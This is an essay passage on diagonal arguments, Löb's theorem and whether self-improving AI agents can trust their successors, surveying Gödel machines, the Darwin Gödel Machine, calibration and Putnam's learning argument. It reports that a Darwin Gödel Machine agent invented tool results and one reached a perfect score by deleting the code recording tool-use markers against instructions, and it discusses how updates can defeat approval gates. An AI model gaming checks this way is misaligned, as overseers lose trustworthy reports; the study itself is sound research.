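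The same reasoning doesn't show that they defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post about the original result, explains the asymmetry. Both programs look for proofs of cooperation, so a short proof that one will cooperate leads to a short proof that the other will. A proof that they defect would have to show that these searches fail, but a formal system can't rule out finding a contradiction, from which any statement would follow.

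Changing which action the program takes when it finds a proof reverses the outcome. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other once k is large enough, even though the policy sounds more generous. The same theorem applies because if a short proof exists that CupodBot defects against its copy, CupodBot finds the proof and defects.

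Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) found such matches counterintuitive enough to collect ten open problems about them. One was to determine what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot, which Duclaux and colleagues settled for their system. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The exchange also turns FairBot into CupodBot, so the two programs must take opposite actions against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k.

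Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an example from the 2022 paper, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and his co-authors had it cooperating with an opponent that always cooperates, but for large k it defects against everyone. If there is a short proof that the program will defect, there is also a short proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the condition "I cooperate" is false, and so the program defects. By bounded Löb's theorem, it therefore does defect, whatever its opponent does. The specialists' mistake suggests that intuition is a poor guide to programs that reason about one another, even when everything about them is finite.

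FairBot is still impractical because, although its search is finite, trying every proof of up to k symbols is infeasible for any interesting k. Duclaux and colleagues prove what their programs do rather than running them. There may also be simpler ways to cooperate. Levine describes programs that run their opponent and respond to what it does, but with some small probability act without running it, so that two of them don't simulate each other forever. Supporters of this approach consider it more robust than FairBot's. FairBot matters here because it shows that the self-reference in Löb's theorem still has definite effects on agents with a fixed limit.

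### How long the proofs must be

Computers have now checked these arguments. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers nine programs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. An automated AI pipeline re-proved 40 of the 45 theorems about how pairs of these programs play. Duclaux and colleagues also formalized the proof system itself and the bounded theorem in about 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote. About 96,000 of those lines prove that the system can check its own proofs using limited resources. Critch had assumed an even stronger version of this result.

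These proofs establish that FairBot cooperates with itself above some value of k, but they don't give that value, and the general bounds don't settle whether it is modest or enormous. For example, suppose that g(k) is (log₂ k)² and that checking a proof really does raise its length to the sixteenth power. Line 2 of the argument then needs (log₂ k)³² to be less than k, which requires k to be above 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The true threshold could be far lower, because the degree-16 bound may be very loose. Levine lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem might have to be if the hypothesis has a proof of k symbols. He suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

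If a program searches for a proof of at most k symbols and finds none, how long is the shortest proof that the search fails? This related question is harder and matters more for trust. Duclaux and colleagues use another contrary program, AntiBot, to show that k symbols are not always enough. AntiBot plays against a copy of itself and searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Any proof it found would therefore be of a false statement, so if the proof system is sound, the search fails and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects" is then true and, for any particular k, provable, but it has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

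FairBot runs into this problem with an opponent that cooperates only because its own search has failed. To cooperate in return, FairBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that another search of the same size fails. Duclaux and colleagues showed that if such a proof exists, the system can prove in about n symbols that it has no contradiction of length n. This consistency proof must take at least nᵋ symbols for some positive ε, but nobody knows whether about n is enough. The question leaves nine of the 78 pairings among their twelve programs undecided.

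The standard remedy for the original, unlimited version of the problem was to verify the failed search in a stronger proof system. When proof length is limited, the only remedy is a higher limit, so an agent that wants to vouch for a successor with limit k needs a larger limit of its own. If a slightly larger limit is enough, an agent that starts with a very high limit could have a long line of successors, each only a little more restricted than the one before. The line will be short if each agent's limit has to be many times its successor's.

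### Tests for self-improvement

Limits help more with the gates that Moser and colleagues study in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. Any such gate that always stops gets at least one update wrong. They acknowledge that for a fixed present system this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. But Rice's theorem doesn't cover their further result, about a gate that only has to find one improvement among the proposals and may even read the code of the program that generates them. Both results hold for any performance measure that depends only on the function a program computes, as long as one achievable score is better than another.

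If the gate runs each of B proposals for at most T steps, and counts a program as successful only if it outputs 1 in that time, it makes no mistakes by this measure. The bad update from the original argument has to run the gate, which takes more than T steps because it tries B proposals for up to T steps each. The update therefore can't finish in time and scores 0. T and B can depend on the present system and on the program that generates the proposals, provided that the gate can calculate them in advance.

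Lewis and Richardson proposed solving this problem for predictions of people by giving the predictor more time than the person. This suits a test laboratory, which can spend a week examining a program that will have a second to respond. But it suits a self-improving agent less well if each successor is meant to think for longer than the agent that approves it.

The gate's guarantee also covers only the score within the time limit, so the true score can fall, as it does in the series of updates that Moser and colleagues construct. For example, the first program might solve all of 100 tasks, but always just after the deadline. Its true score is 100 and its limited score is 0. The first update makes the program fast on one task and makes it fail another. The gate accepts the update because the limited score rises to 1, even though the true score falls to 99. After 50 such updates, the program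 solves 50 tasks quickly and fails the other 50, so both scores are 50.

No program in this series refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. The loss comes entirely from a mismatch between what is measured and what one cares about. If late answers are worthless, the limited score is the right measure and nothing is lost. Otherwise, Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer limit, which would reveal the decline. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the program that generates the updates adapted to the schedule of these tests.

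### Why randomness helps an oracle but not a gate

A reflective oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. Moser and colleagues proved that random answers don't solve the problem for a gate, even one allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. The two results seem to conflict, because in both cases a program learns what the oracle or gate has concluded about it and does the opposite.

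The oracle and the gate differ in which answers count as correct. The program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at an exact tie the oracle may give either answer. The gate has to judge an update that either outputs 1 or doesn't, so only one verdict is correct.

One could try to give the gate the same freedom by letting updates toss coins, scoring each one by its probability of outputting 1, and allowing either verdict on an update that scores exactly the same as the present system. If the present system scores 1/2, an update that runs the gate once and does the opposite of its verdict is now harmless, because the gate can accept it half the time, in which case the update also scores 1/2 and either verdict is allowed. But another update can go through all the gate's possible coin tosses, work out the likelier verdict, and do the opposite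 every time. It scores 0 or 1, so there is no tie, and the gate is wrong about it. Randomness therefore helps only if ties are allowed and nobody can compute the odds. A reflective oracle meets both conditions, and an ordinary gate meets neither.

Keeping the gate's code secret doesn't restore the guarantee either. The update that defeats the gate still exists, although it is harder to find, and whoever writes the updates can learn to predict the gate's decisions by seeing which updates it accepts and rejects.

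### What a limit changes

Limits remove undecidability when the question is about a limited run of a program and the checker has more time than that program. Steinhardt was right that a great deal of useful verification meets these conditions.

When proof length is limited, the Löbian obstacle no longer prevents an agent from proving that a particular successor with a lower limit is trustworthy, though the proof may be far too long to be useful. Fallenstein was right that the obstacle doesn't come from undecidability, and bounded Löb's theorem shows that it doesn't depend on infinite searches either. But she was arguing about successors that improve without end. How much the obstacle would hinder an agent with finitely many successors depends on proof lengths that nobody has calculated.

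Limits on time and proof length help least when agents are equally powerful. Suppose a forecaster for matching pennies could learn to predict every strategy that needs at most t steps per move, while using noticeably fewer than t steps itself. Ben could run the forecaster, play the side to which it gave the lower probability, and still finish within t steps, so it would never learn to predict him. A forecaster that can learn to predict all these strategies must therefore use about t steps or more, which leaves a player who relies on it little or no time to act on the forecast within the same limit.

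## Whether people and working AI systems run into these limits

People make plans and trust their later selves to carry them out. AI systems now write and revise some of the code that runs them. Neither people nor these systems first proved that their own reasoning was sound, which is why Steinhardt doubted that Löb's theorem was much of an obstacle.

The argument treats three claims as one: that capable agents that reason about themselves are possible, that their trust in themselves is justified, and that somebody has a theory of what justifies it, general enough to apply to an agent nobody has built yet. The existence of such agents supports only the first. Medieval masons built cathedrals without a theory of structures. A standing cathedral proves that such a building can stand, but its masons may still have had no good reason to be confident. The choir vaults at Beauvais, built in the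 same period, fell in 1284.

If a theorem shows that certain properties are incompatible, every existing agent must lack at least one of them. A capable agent therefore shows that capability doesn't require the property it lacks. This counts against the view that an agent must prove itself sound before it can act sensibly. Fallenstein didn't hold that view, and doubted only that human reasoning was reliable enough for repeated self-modification. Whether she was right depends partly on how well agents know themselves.

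### How well people predict themselves

In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published a study of 37 students who were finishing their honors theses. The students predicted, on average, that they would need about 34 days, and they took about 55. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. The students also estimated how long they would need if everything went as badly as it could, and their average answer was about 49 days, still less than the average time they took.

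In a study published in 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning compared people's forecasts about themselves with their forecasts about others. A few weeks before a charity flower sale at Cornell University, 83% of the students they asked expected to buy at least one daffodil, but they expected only 56% of their fellow students to buy one. In the end, 43% did. The students' forecasts about their classmates were more accurate than their forecasts about themselves, even though they knew far more about themselves.

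The diagonal argument doesn't apply to these mistakes, because the students were too optimistic and nobody was trying to make a forecast come out wrong. They could have done better by asking how long earlier theses took or how many people usually buy flowers, which is roughly Christiano's advice to treat one's own judgment as evidence. But the students were capable agents even though their confidence in their own forecasts was misplaced, so an agent evidently doesn't need justified self-trust in every matter to be capable.

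### What language models know about their own behavior

Researchers can test language models more thoroughly, because they can put a model in the same situation hundreds of times and count what it does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning as separate models. They used nine sets of tests, on behaviors such as lying under pressure and breaking company policy. In one set, a user pushes back after a model answers exam questions correctly. They measured how often the model gave up its correct answer in each subject, and asked it to predict those rates.

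Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Models that had only a description of the situation scored 0.04, and models that could see the exact test questions scored 0.24. But when they showed models the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted the model's own behavior just as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' self-predictions was a better predictor, at 0.35.

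The models' predictions seem to reflect something about how AI systems behave in general, but very little about how they differ from one another. When only a description was available, asking models about themselves instead of a generic AI agent clearly lowered their estimates of the rate of harmful behavior, by about 15 percentage points. The Cornell students made much the same mistake. The largest models in the study showed no detectable advantage in describing themselves, although the results don't rule out a small one.

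Training can produce narrower kinds of self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October, describes an experiment in which Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations.

The model predicted its own behavior more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behavior, which suggests that it used information an outside observer lacked. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rival explanation, that models predict any similar model well and each model is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses another experiment, in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice according to random numbers. The models' reports of these weights correlated with the real ones at about 0.5. Untrained models couldn't guess the weights,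 so common sense doesn't explain the result. But the training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences without enabling it to observe its own decisions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practiced, but the training also changed their behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. This resembles the problem in the diagonal argument, since making the prediction changes the thing predicted. It is much milder, because the models aren't designed to do the opposite of what is predicted. Measuring the new behavior and training again might make the predictions match the behavior, although nothing guarantees it.

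People and language models therefore haven't solved exact self-prediction. Their predictions of themselves are far too inaccurate for the theorems to matter, but they still accomplish a great deal.

### The Gödel machine

Programs that rewrite themselves come closer to the situation Fallenstein had in mind. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed one that changes its code only when it has proved that the change is worthwhile. The program starts with a way of acting in the world and a set of axioms. These describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever is known about its surroundings, and its utility function. Part of the program searches for pairs consisting of a new piece of code and a proof of this statement:

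expected utility of running the new code now > expected utility of continuing to search.

When it finds such a pair, it runs the new code, which may replace any of the software, including the part that searches for proofs.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its own code only after proving that making the change now is more useful than continuing to search. He proved that every such change is globally optimal in this sense, because continuing to search includes the possibility of finding a better change later. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If an axiom misdescribes the hardware, the machine may correctly derive that a harmful change is useful. The result therefore requires the proved statement to be true, and the machine can't establish in general that everything it proves is true.

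The theorem also doesn't establish how many improvements the machine will be able to prove useful. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore those it can't, and adds that people face the same limits. He argues that later changes won't be destructive because, before making the first change, the machine must prove it useful with all its later consequences taken into account. If the new code will also act on proofs, the machine needs a reason to trust those proofs, and the Löbian obstacle may arise.

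Some changes may not need such a reason. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The faster searcher finds the same proofs sooner, so the machine can compare the two versions without judging whether those proofs are right. Program X from the discussion of successors used a similar comparison with itself. A successor that reasons in a new way would be harder to approve.

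Schmidhuber also considered whether people are Gödel machines that reason with probabilities. "We do not know," he wrote. "We think they better be." The results from the thesis students suggest that people are not.

### Replacing the proof with a test

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the requirement to prove that each change is beneficial, which they considered impossible in practice. Their system begins with one coding agent, a program that gives a language model tools for reading and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines records of its past attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks. If the new version works and can still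 edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also helped with language models that the system hadn't used during the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. Progress soon slowed in a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the agents in the main run got better at improving agents.

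The system lacks the Gödel machine's guarantee, because no theorem shows that a change is better than the alternatives, or even that it is an improvement outside the tests. But the system can recover from bad changes. The line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench included two that scored lower than their parents, and the archive kept earlier versions available after every bad change. Steinhardt had argued that an agent needs to recover from its mistakes, and here recovery worked well. However, the experiments ran in isolated computing environments, where a bad change could do little lasting damage.

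The language model sometimes pretended to use a tool and invented the result, so in another experiment Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the system try to fix this. They detected invented results by looking for special markers that the program recorded whenever it really used a tool. One agent didn't solve the problem but got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. This is a practical case of a score rising without any real improvement, and it happened without anyone constructing a contrary program.

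The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise in this system because the agents don't approve their successors, so they don't have to prove anything about them. A fixed outer program runs the tests and manages the archive, and the agents can't change that program or the underlying language model. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems without some of these restrictions, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by how productive its descendants are likely to be. This is closer to Schmidhuber's comparison, which takes later changes into account, but it is an estimate and not a proof.

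### A proposed threshold for self-improvement

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in July under the title *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, try to say what a program needs in order to keep improving itself. Their program has two parts, a working body and a description from which it can reconstruct its complete code. It simulates its own code for at most T steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified version:

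new code = M(V(f(old code))).

Here f is the simulator, V evaluates the simulation and M makes the change. All three must always finish. Kleene's theorem then guarantees that a program can apply this procedure to itself.

Their first theorem is that such a program can reach any other program through a finite series of changes. The proof uses an M that works through all possible pieces of stored data, with a V that accepts everything, and then an M that outputs the desired program. But a program whose M always returns the old code will never change. The theorem is therefore best read as a claim about what this kind of program could do with a suitable M, and it gives no reason to expect improvement.

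The other results have similar limits. One shows that a program needs a description of itself if it can deliberately rewrite every part of itself and gets no copy of its code from outside. This result doesn't apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which reads its code from ordinary files and doesn't change its language model. Another uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can recognize every improvement. The last two show that, with a suitable V and M, the program makes the same changes as a Gödel machine and that machine's optimality theorem applies to it, again assuming the axioms are consistent.

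Zhang, Yuan and Zhang deal with the Löbian obstacle by replacing exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over the same T steps. None of their five theorems defines this trust or bounds how its errors could build up over many successors. The version that matches the Gödel machine requires proofs again, so the obstacle remains there. They conjecture that lasting self-improvement requires the kind of self-description they define, and conclude that existing evidence doesn't show that current language models have it.

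AI has progressed without a theory of when an agent should trust its successors. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that the major laboratories are investing heavily in agents that refine their own prompts, tools and even parameters, but that most such systems soon stop improving when left to run on their own. Still, the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores without such a theory.

### A million changes

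Fallenstein's reply was that success in ordinary cases doesn't provide the confidence needed for a very long series of self-changes. Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a serious error, and the errors are independent. The probability that a million changes all go well is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

There is therefore about a 63% chance of at least one error. Yet someone who watched the first thousand changes would have a 99.9% chance of seeing none. For a 99% chance that all million changes are error-free, the error rate would have to be about one in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300 million independent trials without an error.

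The calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same, and it doesn't have to. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give the whole series of changes a single error budget. If the total allowed risk is δ, test number k may wrongly accept a change that isn't an improvement with probability at most

δ / [k(k + 1)].

If δ is 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the second about 0.8%, and so on. The sum never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are, even if the errors aren't independent.

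Stricter tests need more observations, but the number grows slowly. By a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a sufficient sample size, the millionth test needs only about four times as many observations as the first, if the improvements are equally large and the test should accept a real one 95% of the time. But an improvement one tenth as large needs about a hundred times as many observations.

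Wu and colleagues tried the method on a simple numerical problem with 2,000 simulated series of changes. In 76.5% of the series, a quick test accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. The stricter method made no such mistakes but used about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test, repeated for each change without a shared budget, also made no mistakes, so this experiment doesn't show that the budget itself helped. Wu and colleagues also point out that finding no mistakes in 2,000 series is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.19%.

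An error budget thus answers the simple version of the arithmetic only for a fixed measure of success. It limits the chance of accepting a change that fails to raise the average score, but a change that raises the average can still cause a rare disaster. The agent must also be unable to alter the tests, the data or the record of budget use. Wu and colleagues say that replacing any part of this checking system requires a separate argument. Fallenstein's AI number 999,999 would probably have to make such a replacement, because tests designed for the first AI may be useless for judging the millionth. The old checking system's long record of good decisions gives little evidence that the new one is safe.

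## What became of earlier diagonal results

Diagonal arguments had refuted several ambitious theories long before anyone asked how an AI could trust its successor. Most of these results are decades old, so we can see what people did next and what they gave up.

### Hilbert's programme and the definition of truth

In the 1920s David Hilbert wanted to protect mathematics from paradox. He proposed writing all of it down as a formal system, then proving the system consistent using only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ended this plan in 1931. Peano arithmetic (PA) seems able to express all the elementary reasoning Hilbert had in mind. If PA can't prove its own consistency, then that reasoning can't prove PA consistent either, let alone set theory.

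In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent anyway. He assigned each PA proof an ordinal, one of the infinite numbers that also label ever stronger proof systems. He showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible, so PA proves no contradiction. PA can prove every step except the claim that the ordinals he used have no endless descent. Anyone who seriously doubted PA would probably doubt that claim too, so Gentzen didn't provide the security Hilbert wanted. But he did measure how much PA was missing, and logicians have since measured many other systems the same way.

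Tarski's theorem, from the same decade, is that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. With such a formula, one could write a sentence that is true exactly when the formula leaves it out, which is a contradiction. Tarski instead defined truth for each language in a richer one. In 1975 Saul Kripke built a language that contains its own word for "true". The word applies to nothing at first, then to "snow is white", then to "'snow is white' is true", and so on, until a further stage would change nothing. The liar sentence never gets a truth value, so it isn't true, but the language can't express that fact. Kripke conceded that expressing it takes a richer language, so part of Tarski's hierarchy is still needed.

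### Putnam and the universal learning machine

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent much of the 1940s and 1950s on inductive logic, a theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Hilary Putnam took him to be looking for a universal method of learning, and in 1963 used a diagonal argument to show that there is none. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, restates Putnam's two conditions for a method that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s:

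- It must converge on the correct predictions for every sequence that a program can generate.
- It must itself be computable.

Ben's trick against a forecaster in matching pennies defeats any computable predictor. The trick is to always choose a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. For example, Laplace's rule, one of the methods in Carnap's family, gives 1 a probability of (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). In this example, the next bit is 1 when both bits have probability 1/2.

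1. Before any bits, the probability of 1 is 1/2, a tie, so the first bit is 1.
2. The probability of 1 is now 2/3, so the second bit is 0.
3. The probability is now 2/4, another tie, so the third bit is 1.
4. The probability is now 3/5, so the fourth bit is 0.

The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. This pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule keeps giving about even odds for the next digit. A better predictor would learn the pattern, but the same procedure would then produce a different sequence that defeats it. If the predictor is computable, so is that sequence, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

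Ray Solomonoff published a possible way around Putnam's argument in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. A weighted mixture of all computable probability distributions meets Putnam's first condition, but no program can calculate it. One reason is that no program can list all the computable distributions and nothing else, because no program can determine which programs will get stuck. Solomonoff and Levin included the programs that get stuck by allowing distributions that lose some probability when a program stops producing bits. They required only that a program could approach each probability from below. The mixture of all these distributions belongs to the same class, so Putnam's argument doesn't exclude it. AIXI uses this mixture.

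However, a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio can rise or fall as the estimates of both increase. Sterkenburg gives another diagonal argument to show that no program can approximate the predictions themselves from below. If one could, we could give the predictor a run of 1s until the program confirmed that the predictor gave the next 1 a probability above 1/2. This would happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is computable. We could then insert a 0, return to 1s until the same thing happened, insert another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence would be computable, and the predictor would give 1 a probability above 1/2 each time a 0 came.

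The Solomonoff–Levin predictor's predictions are still limit-computable. Accepting all limit-computable predictors as methods does not yield a universal one among them, because Putnam's original argument applies to them too. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, concludes that Putnam was right and that the Solomonoff–Levin predictor does not escape his argument. Anyone using this predictor would have to decide in each round when to stop improving the approximation. If a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it.

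I see no good reply to this for machines, but two weaker projects survived. One treats Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal, as Hutter did in AIXI. Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives much guidance, because any computable method counts as an approximation to it for some choice of programming language. The other project combines a limited pool of predictors. If a mixture gives a predictor the initial weight w, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than log₂(1/w) bits, whatever the data. With 1,024 equally weighted predictors, the mixture never falls more than 10 bits behind the best of them. This guarantee is strong and a program can achieve it, but it doesn't protect against a pattern that every predictor in the pool misses.

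Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, found a similar conflict for probabilities of mathematical statements. It seems natural to require that the probability that some number has a property be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it. They showed that, given the axioms of PA and the ordinary rules of probability, this requirement forces every true sentence of arithmetic to have probability 1 and every false one to have probability 0. A formula that defined the probabilities would then define arithmetical truth, contradicting Tarski's theorem. Without the requirement, there are limit-computable probabilities that respect everything PA proves, but no computable ones. Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computability useless for finite reasoners. Logical inductors are computable but become fully consistent only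 in the limit.

### Forecasts that the weather can defy

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid showed that a Bayesian forecaster must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any initial beliefs would make a forecaster calibrated whatever the weather did, but he did not rule it out.

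Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, needed only one page to rule this out. He let the true chance of rain depend on the forecast x:

f(x) = x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x if x is above 1/2.

When the forecast is 30%, it rains 80% of the time, and when the forecast is 70%, it rains 30% of the time. No forecast x equals the resulting frequency of rain, f(x), so any forecast that the forecaster keeps repeating is wrong. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simpler example in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. This is the contrary program D, with the weather as the agent.

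The proof assumes that the forecaster's beliefs and past observations determine her forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that if she may choose her forecasts at random, she can be calibrated against any weather. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against Nature:

1. Let the forecaster announce only multiples of 1/k, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Nature chooses the weather, possibly at random, to make her calibration error as large as possible.
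2. Suppose she knew how Nature was randomizing. She could then work out the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k. Over a long enough period, her expected error would be at most 1/k, where the error is an average of squared differences.
3. She therefore has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, she must also have a single random strategy that does as well against all of them, without knowing which one Nature is using.

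This is the closest precedent for reflective oracles. In both cases, a definite answer would let somebody do the opposite. Random answers remove the contradiction, and a general theorem about games or fixed points shows that suitable probabilities exist.

But the two remedies depend on hiding different things. Foster and Vohra's forecaster can let Nature know the probability of each forecast, as long as Nature chooses the weather before seeing which forecast is drawn. Otherwise Nature could make it rain every time the forecast was 30%, and that forecast would be wrong. A reflective oracle has to hide only its probabilities. Its answer can be seen, because either answer is correct at an exact tie. Foster and Vohra's remedy also has the advantage that a program can carry it out. It requires only agreement with long-run frequencies, while a reflective oracle must be right about each program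 it covers.

Foster and Hart describe a forecasting method that works even when Nature sees the forecast. It relaxes the standard of calibration by smoothly combining days with similar forecasts, so that 69.9% and 70% are treated as related. The forecaster then doesn't have to randomize. If it rains exactly when her forecast is below 50%, she can alternate between 49.9% and 50.1%, and it will rain on half of these days. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella loses almost nothing from the relaxed standard. Foster and Hart also show that when players make such forecasts about one another and respond optimally to them, they play close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time. Under the stricter standard, with random forecasts, players reach only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which their choices may be correlated.

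Dawid had hoped for beliefs that would always prove reliable, but calibration turned out to be a weaker sign of reliability than it had seemed. If rainy and dry days alternate, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has missed the pattern. Foster and Vohra's later paper describes a more general result by Alvaro Sandroni. This result covers any test that ends after a fixed number of days and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass with probability at least 1 − ε by choosing forecasts at random in a suitable way.

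Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a partial remedy for this problem, a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if she can factor large numbers. The test treats some weather sequences as a number followed by its factors, and fails anyone who didn't expect the correct factors when they appear. So the ignorant forecaster may need far more computing power than the person testing her.

### Legg's limit on elegant predictors

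Putnam's argument leaves open whether a simple program could learn nearly everything. Shane Legg took up this question in his 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. His predictors have unlimited time and data, and they guess the next bit rather than assign it a probability. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

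A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one short program can learn any endlessly repeated string, however long the string is. But every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence, because adding a few instructions to reverse the predictor's output produces a program that defeats it. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also showed that some such predictors are only slightly longer than this.

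Legg then proved that beyond some level of complexity, nobody can prove that such a predictor works. Suppose a sound proof system could prove, for a large n, that some program p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could search all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and then print p. The search program needs only the rules of the proof system and the number n, and n takes about log n bits to write down. The search program would be a short description of p, but p has no description much shorter than n bits. For large n this is a contradiction, so there is no such proof. Legg estimated that the limit sets in when n is around 1,000 bits, about the length of a long sentence.

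Foster and Vohra got around Oakes's theorem by randomizing the forecasts, but I know of no similar way around Legg's theorem. Randomness fails here, as it did for the self-improvement gate, because a program can estimate the odds. Legg pointed out that the result also applies to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict what their actions will lead to. His theorem implies that a program nearly as general as AIXI can't be simple. It is the strongest precedent for a lasting limit on an elegant theory of agency.

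Another of Legg's results makes the limit less severe. A single short program can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. Complex predictors are therefore necessary only for sequences that are impossible to compute in practice, which we may never encounter. However, the short program is far too slow to use, and limiting its running time brings back the original problem, as it did for time-limited forecasters in matching pennies. Legg thought it best to restrict both the predictors and the sequences, but warned that this would make the analysis much harder.

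### Refuting a goal or an assumption

Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, asks what physicists should conclude from a proof that something is impossible. Such a proof derives a contradiction from several ingredients, including a goal, physical assumptions and the mathematical structures that represent them. Physicists must give up at least one, but the proof doesn't determine which.

Dardashti's main example is a theorem that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967. Physicists had hoped to unify the symmetries of space and time with the internal symmetries of particles, such as the one that relates protons to neutrons. Coleman and Mandula showed that the two kinds could be combined only trivially, with neither affecting the other, and most physicists gave up. Between 1971 and 1974, three groups with other aims combined them in what physicists now call supersymmetry. Their papers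 didn't mention the theorem. They had used a more general kind of algebra than Coleman and Mandula had assumed. Dardashti concludes that a no-go theorem is at first most useful as a guide to what one might change, and that it becomes a good argument against the goal only when the alternatives have failed as well.

Dardashti thinks impossibility proofs in mathematics are different, because people seldom disagree about what they imply. Although the diagonal theorems are mathematics, his question is still the right one to ask about them, because the dispute over agency is about whether their conditions capture what we want from an agent.

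A theorem refutes a goal when dropping any of the theorem's conditions would mean abandoning the goal. Hilbert wanted a consistency proof by elementary means because only such a proof would satisfy a doubter, so Gödel's theorem refuted his goal even though Gentzen later proved consistency by other means. Putnam's argument refuted the goal of a universal learning machine, since a machine has to be computable. Oakes's result refuted only the assumption that forecasts would be deterministic, because people wanted reliable forecasts and didn't particularly need deterministic ones. Nachbar's result was similar, since the grain-of-truth solution gave up only his purity condition, which few people would mind losing.

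The Löbian obstacle is harder to classify, which may be why the argument about it has lasted so long. Fallenstein treated provable trust as close to the goal itself, while Rogers and Christiano treated it as a replaceable assumption, so they could all accept the theorem and still disagree about what it refutes.

### The pattern and how far to trust it

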